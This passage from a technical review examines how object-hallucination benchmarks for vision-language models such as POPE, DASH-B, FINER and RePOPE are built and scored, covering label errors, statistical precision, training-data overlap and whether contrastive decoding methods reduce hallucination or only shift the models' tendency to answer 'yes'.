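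They tested the first three on 2,000 images from Objects365, a collection with 365 classes, with six present and six absent objects per image. The published precision and recall imply these false-yes rates:

| Model | Co-occurrence | Similarity | Image match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 17.0% | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.3% | 17.6% | 22.8% |
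| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.7% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.0% | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.7% | 20.0% | 24.1% |

The order of the three rules is the same for every model. Choosing absent objects by how well they match the image produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many false yeses as choosing them by co-occurrence. Part of the increase could come from missing labels, because an object that is present but unlabelled would match the image very well.

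The length of the class list also affects the result. When Xie and colleagues removed some of the absent classes from the pool, the models' precision rose because the best remaining distractors were less misleading. The difficulty of "adversarial" questions therefore differs between a list of 80 classes and one of 365. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's false-yes rate was about 5% on POPE's adversarial split and 10.7% with the co-occurrence rule on Objects365, although the images also differed.

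A combined test with distractors from all three rules lowered precision to between 55% and 68%. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that the rules find different weaknesses, but the drop is largely the base-rate effect again if the combined test had 18 absent objects per image instead of six, since that gives a model three times as many chances to give a false yes. With 18 absent objects, LLaVA-NeXT-8B's false-yes rate would be 21%, which fits the separate results much better than the 64% required with six, a rate more than twice as high as under any single rule.

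They tested false descriptions on 500 MSCOCO images and compared the results with POPE's adversarial split. Precision fell by between 9.0 points (InternVL2.5-8B) and 23.5 points (LLaVA-NeXT-8B). LLaVA-NeXT-8B's implied false-yes rate rose from 9.5% to 43.5%, and InternVL2.5-8B's from 10.3% to 21.5%. The hit rates were nearly the same as on POPE, which suggests that the "yes" questions still named objects without describing them. If so, a program could reject every false description from the wording alone, by answering "no" to any question that includes a description.

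### Searching for systematic errors

The methods so far start with an image and look for a misleading object. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, started with an object and looked for images in which a model falsely reports it. They searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web, for 380 objects. For each object, the procedure had five steps:

1. A language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a vision-language model report the object by mistake, without mentioning the object itself.
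2. In one version of the method, these descriptions served directly as search queries. In the other, an image generator turned them into pictures, and the software adjusted each picture until the target model was likely to say "yes" while a separate object detector found nothing.
3. The software retrieved 20 real images for each query and kept those for which the model said "yes" and the detector's confidence was very low.
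4. It then retrieved 50 similar images for each success, removed near-duplicates and repeated the test.
5. Finally, it grouped the remaining images into clusters.

The fourth step separates systematic errors from isolated ones by requiring the model to make the error on a whole group of similar images. For PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, the search found more than 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images.

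Some clusters are easy to explain. PaliGemma reported ptarmigans, which are mountain birds, in pictures of empty mountainsides. Others are much harder to predict from a list of objects that appear together. PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, possibly because leopard-patterned beads exist, and a version of LLaVA-NeXT reported dams in cartoons of frogs. The version of the method that adjusted generated pictures found more clusters than the text-only version, and many of them were further from the original descriptions.

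Augustin and colleagues also made a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from images that had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people checked every image, leaving 1,341 without the object in question, covering 70 objects. The benchmark adds a similar number of images that do contain the objects. Three open models that had played no part in the selection had these false-yes rates:

| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
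|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 2.7% | 59.1% |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1% | 55.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2% | 39.9% |

Of the three models, PaliGemma 2-3B had the lowest false-yes rate on POPE and the highest on DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini had a lower rate than all three on DASH-B, at 23.3%.

Training on such images helps, but the improvement may not show up in POPE scores. Fine-tuning the original PaliGemma on images from the search, excluding those in DASH-B, raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0% but slightly lowered its accuracy on POPE, from 87.2% to 86.4%. On DASH-B, the model gave more correct "yes" answers and fewer false ones, so the gain didn't come only from a stronger bias towards "no".

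### False details and empty answers

An absent object can also appear in a longer question about things that are mostly in the image. In *FINER* (2026), Xiao, Kim and colleagues wrote questions at seven levels of detail, each with one mistake. For a photograph of a cat on a chair, the first level might be "Can you see the wolf in this image?" Later levels describe the cat's coat, head and ears correctly but put the cat on a sofa, or give the chair the wrong colours.

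In a set of 320 examples, InternVL3.5-14B rejected about 80% of the simplest false questions and about 20% of the most detailed ones. In a second set of 1,687 examples, the rejection rate fell from about 58% to about 15%. But the right answer was always "no" in this experiment, so a stronger tendency to say "yes" to long questions would produce the same decline as a failure to notice the mistake.

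The main benchmark avoids this by pairing each false question with a true one and giving each question five possible answers. If the image shows a cat and a door frame, the question "Can you see cat and pillar?" has one "yes" option and four that begin "No, but I can see" and name different objects. The model has to answer both questions correctly, so guessing scores 4%. On the smaller of the two collections, InternVL3.5-14B scored 74.5% when the false detail was an object, 68.1% when it was an attribute and 47.0% when it was a relation between objects. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored between 75.7% and 77.8% on all three.

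The attribute questions in *H-POPE* are a simpler test of the same kind. The harder version takes its false attributes from other objects in the same image, which makes them plausible without using a model's errors to select them.

Another approach is to ask an open question for which no object is a correct answer. *NOPE* (Negative Object Presence Evaluation), which Lovenia, Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this and checks the reply for words such as "nothing" or "none". A question like "What is on the table?" doesn't name an absent object, so the model has to name one itself to hallucinate. However, a program could get full marks by always replying "nothing" unless the test also includes questions that have an object as the answer.

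*FINER* includes related questions with a false premise. If the image shows a puppy looking out of a dark green door, the question might be "What is looking out of the door with a light gray color?" The right answer corrects the colour instead of naming the puppy. InternVL3.5-14B got 21.8% of these pairs right, and Gemini-2.5-Flash got 58.2%.

### What difficult questions can't measure

The obvious objection to these newer tests is that they select questions because models fail on them. The three open models have an average false-yes rate of 51% on DASH-B, but this doesn't mean that they invent half of the objects people ask about. Dividing the 950,000 images by the size of ReLAION-5B wouldn't give an ordinary error rate either, because the search looked only at images close to its queries, for a limited list of objects, and discarded many others.

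Selection also affects comparisons between models. The search kept only images that fooled its target model, but when Augustin and colleagues tried them on other models, the results varied widely. Of the images that the text-based search found for the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT, 67% also fooled the Vicuna version, which differs only in its language model, but only 14% fooled Llama 3.2-VL. A benchmark built from these images would favour models unlike LLaVA-NeXT. The CLIP-based tests could have a similar problem, because some vision-language models, including LLaVA-NeXT, use CLIP as their vision encoder.

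For *FINER*, Xiao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to check the false details, and rewrote ambiguous ones when the model couldn't pick out the true detail. This removes many faulty questions, but it may also remove fair questions that are difficult for Qwen models.

The selection also depends on the wording of the question. Augustin and colleagues tested their images with 11 phrasings. The two LLaVA-NeXT models still said "yes" about 80% of the time on average. PaliGemma said "yes" 72% of the time on average, but only 31% of the time with "Is OBJ in the image?" (OBJ stands for the object), which is close to the phrasing in its training data. Some of the errors therefore depended on the combination of image and phrasing.

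None of this makes the difficult tests useless. Xiao and colleagues ran several models on both POPE and DASH-B, with these accuracies:

| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.5% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.6% | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.2% | 58.0% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 74.6% |

The best model on POPE is the worst on DASH-B, where it is not far above chance. Scores span about 3 points on POPE and 23 on DASH-B. The selection of images alone doesn't easily explain the change in ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-7B might have been at a disadvantage because its predecessor's errors helped to choose the images, yet it came second.

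### Matching the sampling rule to the purpose

The best choice of absent objects depends on what the evaluator wants to find out:

| Purpose | Absent objects | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate over a list of classes | A large random sample | False-yes rate |
| Errors when software checks a whole list | All absent classes, or a random sample scaled up | False objects per image, and precision at the real balance |
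| Effect of familiar combinations | Random and adversarial samples for the same images | Both false-yes rates |
| Weaknesses to repair in one model | A search based on that model's own errors | The kinds of image and object that cause errors |
| Comparison on hard cases | Difficult objects chosen without the compared models or close relatives | Hit rate and false-yes rate |

The table doesn't cover ordinary use because none of these rules samples the questions that people really ask. Random sampling probably makes the questions too easy, since it produces ones that few people would ask, such as whether there is a giraffe in a kitchen, while adversarial sampling probably makes them too hard. If a quarter of users' questions about absent objects were like the adversarial ones and the rest were like the random ones, LLaVA-1.5-7B's false-yes rate would be about 5%. A developer with records of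 real questions could measure the mixture instead of guessing it, or test the model on a sample of those questions.

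## Are the labels right, and can the test still tell models apart?

Every score so far treats MSCOCO's labels as the truth. In April 2025, Neuhaus and Hein published RePOPE, a new set of labels for the benchmark's 500 MSCOCO images. Two people went through the images and agreed, for each question, whether the object was visible, not visible or a borderline case. They found many more errors among the "yes" labels than among the "no" labels:

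| POPE's label | Split | Object present | Object absent | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | All three | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | Random | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| "No" | Popular | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| "No" | Adversarial | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |
| "No" | Average | 1.7% | 94.0% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a lookalike or a related object. MSCOCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels come from objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear or an airport vehicle counts as a car.

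The "no" labels are less reliable on the popular and adversarial splits, as expected, since an object that is common or usually appears with the others in the picture is more likely to be there unnoticed.

RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions, which leaves about 2,700 questions per split. "Yes" is the right answer to 42% to 44% of them, so the short formulas for balanced tests no longer apply, and a program that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of about 60%.

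### How wrong labels reward a ready "yes"

When an absent object has a "yes" label, POPE counts a correct "no" as a missed object. Of the 1,500 "yes" labels, 139 have this error and another 207 are ambiguous. A model that agreed with Neuhaus and Hein on every clear case would have an average F1 of about 92% on the original POPE if it answered "yes" to all the ambiguous questions, and about 86% if it answered "no" to all of them. Even if its answers to the ambiguous questions all matched POPE's labels, it could not score above 94%.

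The effect on real models is large. The F1 scores and hit rates below are averages over the three splits, with the result on POPE's labels first and the result on RePOPE's second:

| Model | F1 | Rank of 17 | Hit rate | False yeses, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% → 91.3% | 1 → 10 | 93.5% → 99.0% | 60 → 111 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% → 94.1% | 2 → 3 | 86.0% → 94.6% | 22 → 45 |
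| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% → 91.1% | 4 → 12 | 92.1% → 97.8% | 48 → 101 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% → 94.1% | 12 → 2 | 83.1% → 93.4% | 12 → 33 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% → 92.9% | 14 → 4 | 79.7% → 90.1% | 10 → 29 |

Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the old and new F1 scores is 0.005, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On the adversarial split, the correlation is higher, at 0.70.

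The counts also show that POPE penalised the more cautious models. On the random split, Ovis2-8B missed 210 objects according to the original labels, but at least 160 of those were absent or ambiguous. The published totals imply that it correctly rejected between 94 and 116 of the 139 absent objects with "yes" labels. InternVL2.5-26B correctly rejected between 64 and 88, so it gave more wrong answers about these objects, but POPE counted those answers as correct.

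Correcting those 139 labels also nearly doubled most models' false yeses on the random split. The correction marked the objects as absent, and many of them are lookalikes that had already fooled a human annotator. These relabelled objects make up under 9% of the absent objects on the corrected random split but at least half of Ovis2-8B's false yeses. The corrected split is therefore no longer a random sample of absent objects, and its false-yes rate would be a poor basis for estimating errors over a whole list of classes. On the adversarial split, false yeses fell slightly for most models because the relabelling also removed or corrected 142 questions to which "yes" was right or defensible.

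Some of the bias toward "no" in earlier results also came from the labels. On POPE, 12 of the 17 models had a lower share of "yes" answers than the labels, compared with only six on RePOPE. Ovis2-8B's criterion moves from +0.28 on POPE to +0.02 on RePOPE, which is almost neutral, while InternVL2.5-26B's moves from −0.23 to −0.62, a stronger bias toward "yes".

The new F1 ranking still doesn't show which model is better at telling whether an object is present. On the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B has a sensitivity (d′) of 3.41 and Ovis2-8B has 3.25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, InternVL2.5-26B fell to tenth place mainly because it answers "yes" too readily, and a higher threshold for answering "yes" might raise its rank.

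### A larger relabelling with steadier rankings

In September 2026, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues reported a much larger relabelling in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. It covered four datasets for object detection, the task of drawing a box around each object and naming it. For MSCOCO, they used the 5,000 validation images from the 2017 edition. Several people marked every object they could find, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then judged each object's class.

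The number of labelled objects in the MSCOCO images rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Part of the increase comes from objects that MSCOCO had deliberately labelled as a group. Missing objects were by far the most common error (16,219 cases), and only 254 boxes had the wrong class. Many of the missing objects were small. Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was fairly certain, 2,685 were missing.

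This result doesn't necessarily contradict RePOPE, where wrong "yes" labels were the main problem, because the two studies count different things. A box around the twentieth person in a crowd adds to the number of objects but doesn't change the answer to "Is there a person in the image?" POPE also asks about a class at most once per image and split, however many boxes the class has, so a single mistaken box can matter more.

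Penquitt and colleagues found that model rankings were "largely stable". On MSCOCO, six detectors had average precision (the usual score for object detection) between 28.7 and 56.9 with the original labels. With the new labels, all six scores fell by between 0.1 and 5.2 points, and the order changed only within two neighbouring pairs. The F1 scores of the 17 models on POPE span only 4.4 points, so label errors that shift scores by similar amounts can reorder the whole list. POPE's errors also affect models unequally, depending on how readily they answer "yes".

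Relabeling can change rankings in detection too. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the detector Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first. The three detectors that had been ahead of it scored between 65 and 79 with the original labels and about 27 with the new ones.

Any relabelling also calls for caution, because the larger study found that people tend to accept a class suggested to them. For kitchen objects in MSCOCO, support for the suggested class was about 17 percentage points higher among annotators who saw the suggestion than among those who saw none. For animals, the difference was 4.5 points. POPE's questions name an object, so people checking them could be influenced in the same way. If so, RePOPE may have missed some wrong "yes" labels.

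### How precise is a score?

Perfect labels would still leave sampling error. For an accuracy of 90% on 3,000 independent questions, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 3,000) = 0.55 percentage points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.1 points.

The questions are not independent, though. Each image has six of them, and a dark or cluttered photograph can cause several errors at once. If r is the correlation between errors on the same image, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 5r. A correlation of 0.1 would widen the interval to ±1.3 points, and 0.3 would widen it to ±1.7. These values are hypothetical, but r could be measured from the published answers to every question in Jayakumar and Thilak's audit.

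Repeated classes add to the problem, especially on the popular split, where a handful of common objects supply most of the "no" questions. If a model misjudges what counts as a dining table, it will make the same mistake on many images, so the 3,000 questions provide less independent evidence about how it handles objects in general.

Averaging the three splits reduces sampling error less than the total of 9,000 questions suggests, because the splits share the same "yes" questions. For Ovis2-8B, treating all 9,000 questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.31 points. Counting each "yes" question only once raises it to about 0.48, before accounting for shared images or classes.

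The gaps between models are often smaller than this. On the original labels, the accuracies of the 17 models run from 87.1% to 90.5%, so neighbouring models differ by an average of 0.2 points. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of the noise, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If exactly one of two models is right on 8% of 3,000 questions, the standard error of the gap is 0.52 points. At that rate, it would take about 12,000 independent questions to distinguish a half-point gap from chance at the usual 95% level.

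POPE can still show clear differences in how models behave even where accuracy and F1 barely differ, because the hit rate and the false-yes rate separate the same models much better. Hit rates on the original labels range from 77.3% to 95.9%, with standard errors of about one point or less. On the corrected adversarial split, false-yes rates range from 3.8% for PaliGemma2-3B to 31.0% for a preference-tuned version of InternVL2.5-26B.

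### Scores of newer models

*InternVL3.5* (2025), a developer's report from August 2025, lists average POPE scores for 28 models. They range from 82.4 to 91.1. Five of them appear here beside their scores on *HallusionBench*, the test of illusions and misleading images:

| Model | POPE | *HallusionBench* |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 90.7 | 41.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91.1 | 49.9 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 90.7 | 57.3 |
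| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 86.9 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 85.9 | 64.5 |

A model with about 1 billion parameters ties with one of 241 billion on POPE. *HallusionBench* also measures other skills, so a different ranking there doesn't prove that POPE is wrong. But the tie is a strong sign that POPE is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer rise as models improve. If the POPE scores are F1 scores on the original labels, the highest is only one to three points below the 92% to 94% we would expect from an accurate model.

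Low-scoring models may not be worse at recognizing objects, either. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V could have lost points by correctly answering "no" when MSCOCO had labelled a lookalike as the object in question. The report gives only one average per model, so readers can't check whether this happened.

RePOPE does little to reduce the saturation. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models recognise over 90% of present objects and reject over 90% of absent ones, and they recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B.

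None of these scores is for a leading commercial model of 2026, and a 2025 score is weak evidence about one. Developers also differ in whether they publish POPE results. *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025), on small models for mobile devices, still includes POPE among its three hallucination tests. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares its largest model with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on several dozen benchmarks, including *HallusionBench* but not POPE. In May 2026, the data company DatologyAI also left POPE out of the 20 public benchmarks in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026).

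Papers on reducing hallucination, including *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (September 2026) and *RVSD* (September 2026), still use all three of POPE's image collections. RePOPE covers only MSCOCO, so *Mask What Matters* had to keep the original labels for the other two.

### MSCOCO images in training data

Many models have probably been trained on POPE's images, which come from MSCOCO's 2014 validation set. In 2017, the dataset's makers moved about 35,000 of that set's 40,000 images into the training set, so about seven in eight of POPE's images should be in it. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2017 training set as widely used for pretraining and instruction tuning.

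Developers' own descriptions confirm that MSCOCO is common in training data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists it among the sources used to teach the model to locate objects. For older models, *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) lists MSCOCO captions in the training data of InternVL2, and RefCOCO, VQAv2 and GQA in the training data of LLaVA-1.5. Switching to the GQA version of POPE therefore doesn't guarantee that the pictures are new to the model.

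How much this raises POPE scores is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), who searched training sets for near-copies of the images in 66 benchmarks for *FineVision*. In three open training sets, 2.15% to 3.05% of the images matched. When they removed the matches and retrained a small model with 460 million parameters, its average score fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points. But POPE was not among the 11 benchmarks in that average, and the search sometimes flagged different charts made from the same template as matches. Removing images also removes useful training data, so the drop isn't purely a measure of memorised answers.

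A model trained on MSCOCO's labels might also learn their mistakes, such as calling a scooter a motorcycle, which would raise its score on POPE and lower it on RePOPE. This could explain why the 8B and 26B versions of InternVL2.5 fell in the ranking, but a tendency to answer "yes" would explain it equally well, and the 38B and 78B versions rose. Testing the same models on newly taken photographs with equally careful labels would help to separate the two explanations.

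Some developers try to remove the overlap. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter, used in the later stages of training, that covers 29 benchmarks, including hallucination tests. It discards a training example only if both the image and the text closely resemble a benchmark item. A POPE photograph with a long caption could pass this filter because the caption doesn't resemble a question like "Is there a chair in the image?"

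## Can a method raise its score without seeing better?

A method can raise a model's POPE score just by changing how readily the model answers "yes" or how random its answers are, yet papers on reducing hallucination often present a higher score as proof that a method works. The most closely studied case is contrastive decoding, a family of methods from 2023 and 2024 that need no retraining.

### Subtracting a degraded view

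In contrastive decoding, the software runs the model on the normal input and on a degraded version of it, then subtracts the second set of scores from the first. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which adds random noise to the image. The new score of each token is

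new score = (1 + α) × score with the normal image − α × score with the noisy image,

where α sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1.

Leng and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't see an image clearly relies on what is usually true. When they added noise to a picture of a black banana, for example, "yellow" and "green" became more likely and "black" less likely. Subtracting the scores for the noisy image from those for the original should remove this bias and leave what the image contributes.

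For a yes/no question, the formula reduces to a change in the yes/no margin. If m is the margin with the normal image and m′ the margin with the noisy one, then

new margin = m + α × (m − m′).

Suppose a model wrongly reports a mouse beside a keyboard with a margin of 1, and noise raises the margin to 3 because the two objects usually appear together. With α = 1, the new margin is 1 + (1 − 3) = −1, so the answer changes to "no". The correction works only if noise makes the false "yes" more likely. If noise lowers the margin, the formula pushes the answer towards "yes".

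Other versions of contrastive decoding leave the input image unchanged. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), adds a misleading instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector." Self-introspective decoding (SID), from *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), leaves the instruction unchanged too. After an early layer, it keeps only the 10% of image tokens that receive the least attention.

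All three methods include a plausibility constraint, which stops the subtraction from promoting nonsensical tokens. A token is kept only if its probability with the normal input is at least β times that of the most probable token. With the usual β of 0.1, "yes" is removed if it is less than a tenth as probable as "no", and vice versa.

Leng and colleagues reported gains on POPE of up to 5.8 points in accuracy and 7.4 in F1. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO images, with false-yes rates calculated from the published precision and recall:

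| Split | Decoding | Accuracy | F1 | Hit rate | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Regular | 83.3% | 81.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% |
| Random | VCD | 87.7% | 87.2% | 83.3% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial | Regular | 79.0% | 77.6% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Adversarial | VCD | 80.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 21.5% |

With VCD, accuracy and F1 rose on both splits, but the model also said more often that absent objects were present. On the adversarial split, it did so for about 100 more of the 1,500 absent objects than without VCD. For InstructBLIP, however, the hit rate on the random split stayed at about 79% while the false-yes rate fell from 17.8% to 10.3%.

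### Sampling against greedy decoding

The "regular" baseline in these comparisons used sampling, which picks each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), which reprints the VCD results, warns against calling this baseline greedy. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, greedy decoding is right every time, while sampling is wrong one time in ten.

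Yin and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.1% on POPE's random split with greedy decoding and 83.6% with sampling. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) also found that greedy decoding did better on POPE for all four models it compared.

The plausibility constraint removes part of this handicap. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned a probability of 8.8% to "yes" and 91.2% to "no", the right answer. Ordinary sampling would give the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With the constraint, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%, which excludes "yes", so the model always answers "no". Sampling then gives the same result as greedy decoding on this question, without any contrast between images.

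Yin and colleagues then applied the constraint by itself. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO images, with the yes-rate in brackets:

| Decoding | Random split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% (39.8%) | 80.2% (43.2%) |
| Sampling, constraint only | 85.4% (39.8%) | 81.8% (43.3%) |
| Sampling, constraint and ICD | 85.4% (39.8%) | 81.8% (43.3%) |
| Sampling, constraint and SID | 86.6% (41.9%) | 80.9% (47.5%) |
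| Sampling, constraint and VCD | 87.8% (46.4%) | 81.1% (52.9%) |
| Greedy, no contrast | 87.1% (39.2%) | 83.6% (42.6%) |

The constraint accounts for all of ICD's gain here, but for 1.8 of VCD's 4.2-point gain on the random split, so Yin and colleagues' claim that it accounts for nearly all the gains from contrastive decoding is too strong. VCD's other 2.4 points came with a 6.6-point rise in the yes-rate. On the adversarial split, VCD and SID did worse than the constraint alone, and every sampled version did worse than plain greedy decoding.

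Huo and colleagues had published results in 2024 that were a warning sign. Without the constraint, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the random split was 83.3% with VCD and 82.7% with ICD, both below the 84.9% from ordinary sampling, though SID still reached 87.2%. Their results also suggest that InstructBLIP's improvement depended heavily on the baseline. Its accuracy on the random split, averaged over the three image collections, was 84.6% with greedy decoding and 84.5% when they added VCD.

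Later papers that use a greedy baseline also report contrastive methods that fail to improve on it. In *Revisit What You See* (2025), two other contrastive methods, CODE and DoLa, were less accurate than greedy decoding on the random split for LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

### A push towards "yes"

Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so any remaining change must come from the contrast. Yin and colleagues ran VCD and SID this way and compared them with two sham methods, which they designed to raise the score without reducing hallucination. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, again with yes-rates in brackets, were:

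| Method | COCO, random | COCO, adversarial | GQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% (39.2%) | 83.6% (42.6%) | 80.9% (53.9%) |
| VCD | 88.6% (46.4%) | 81.9% (53.1%) | 78.0% (63.3%) |
| SID | 87.9% (42.4%) | 82.3% (47.9%) | 79.9% (57.8%) |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6% (40.2%) | 83.7% (44.0%) | 80.5% (55.9%) |
| Sham: close calls to "yes" | 89.6% (44.2%) | 83.6% (50.1%) | 76.4% (65.9%) |

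VCD moved the model towards "yes" on all three tests. Accuracy rose on COCO random, where the model leaned towards "no", and fell on GQA adversarial, where it already leaned towards "yes". The second sham method followed the same pattern and beat VCD on both COCO splits.

VCD's accuracy gain on COCO random came with a large increase in hallucination. The published figures imply that VCD found about 130 more present objects but also wrongly said yes to about 85 more absent ones, which raised the false-yes rate from 2.1% to 7.8%. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.75 to 2.46, so the model became worse at telling present objects from absent ones even though its accuracy rose.

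This happens because noise had the opposite effect from the one Leng and colleagues intended. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was given only the noisy images from COCO random, its yes-rate fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. Noise hides objects, so the model answers "no" more often, and subtracting the scores from the noisy image pushes the final answer towards "yes". Yin and colleagues illustrated this with a picture in which the model counted four uncut fruits. As they added noise, its count fell to three, then two, then zero.

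Heavier degradation can shift the answers more. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), a compressed LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 0.3% of POPE questions when given only the noisy images. VCD raised the model's yes-rate from 42.1% to 57.8% and lowered its accuracy from 85.9% to 83.2%. These figures imply that the false-yes rate quadrupled, from 6% to 25%.

A better balance between "yes" and "no" doesn't always raise accuracy, either. On the random split of A-OKVQA, VCD raised the yes-rate from 45.1% to 52.0% but lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 86.8%. The second sham method reached a similar yes-rate, 51.3%, and its accuracy was 89.0%. VCD therefore seems to make some answers worse as well as moving the threshold. With greedy decoding, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on all six A-OKVQA and GQA splits.

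The sham methods show that a gain of this size isn't evidence of less hallucination. But two methods can reach the same score by changing different answers, so testing whether contrastive decoding works the same way as the sham methods requires comparing their answers to individual questions.

### Does the shift follow the errors?

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how far each method moved the yes/no margin on every question. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on the 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images. In the VCD run, 257 of the model's original "yes" answers were false and 3,453 were correct.

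A method that suppresses hallucination should push false answers towards "no" more strongly than correct ones. Bendre and colleagues ranked the answers by the size of this push and calculated the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.5 means the push doesn't distinguish false answers from correct ones.

| Method | AUC | Mean shift, false "yes" | Mean shift, correct "yes" | False answers pushed towards "yes" |
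|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's result can't be distinguished from chance, since the 95% confidence interval for its AUC includes 0.5. VCD also made the model more confident in nearly all of its hallucinations. ICD's shifts were in the right direction on average, but tiny compared with the median margin of 3.16.

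SID is less clear-cut. Its shifts carry some information about which answers are false, although most of them are in the wrong direction. Bendre and colleagues dismiss the relation because hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in SID's shifts. But this percentage stays low even when the shifts for true and false answers differ noticeably, because only about 7% of the "yes" answers were false.

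The researchers also checked whether the model had the information needed for a selective correction. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal state. By layer 8 of 32, a probe could predict whether the object was present with an AUC of 0.96. VCD's shift didn't peak until layer 19, and later layers reversed most of it. As Bendre and colleagues acknowledge, the timing alone proves little, because a late correction can still use this information.

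The probes also help explain why subtraction works so badly. Some information about the object survives in the degraded run, where the probes' AUC was 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for ICD. Subtracting one run from the other cancels whatever information they share.

A result near 0.5 could also mean that the test was too crude to detect a real effect. To rule this out, Bendre and colleagues used a probe to build an artificial shift, with an AUC of 0.885, that suppressed "yes" when the object was probably absent. They then mixed small amounts of it into VCD's shift. The test could detect an addition of 0.15, while VCD's average shift was 3.64, so the test would have detected even a weak tendency to target hallucinations.

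### One number for every question

The most telling control replaces the contrast with a constant. Bendre and colleagues added the same number to the margin of all 9,000 questions, which moves the threshold but can't use anything about a particular image. Adding 0.84 gave the best accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.49% |
| VCD | 85.04% |
| ICD | 85.04% |
| SID | 85.89% |
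| VCD's average shift as a constant | 86.48% |
| ICD's average shift as a constant | 84.93% |
| SID's average shift as a constant | 86.43% |
| Best constant | 86.86% |

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, adding 0.84 means answering "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" a probability above 30%. Bendre and colleagues chose this number using the same questions they scored, which gives it a slight advantage. The average-shift constants don't have that advantage, because calculating them requires no labels. Replacing VCD's or SID's per-question shifts with their average still improved accuracy, so the variation in the shifts lowered accuracy overall. Lee's constant-shift test of preference-tuned models, described earlier, is the same kind of control.

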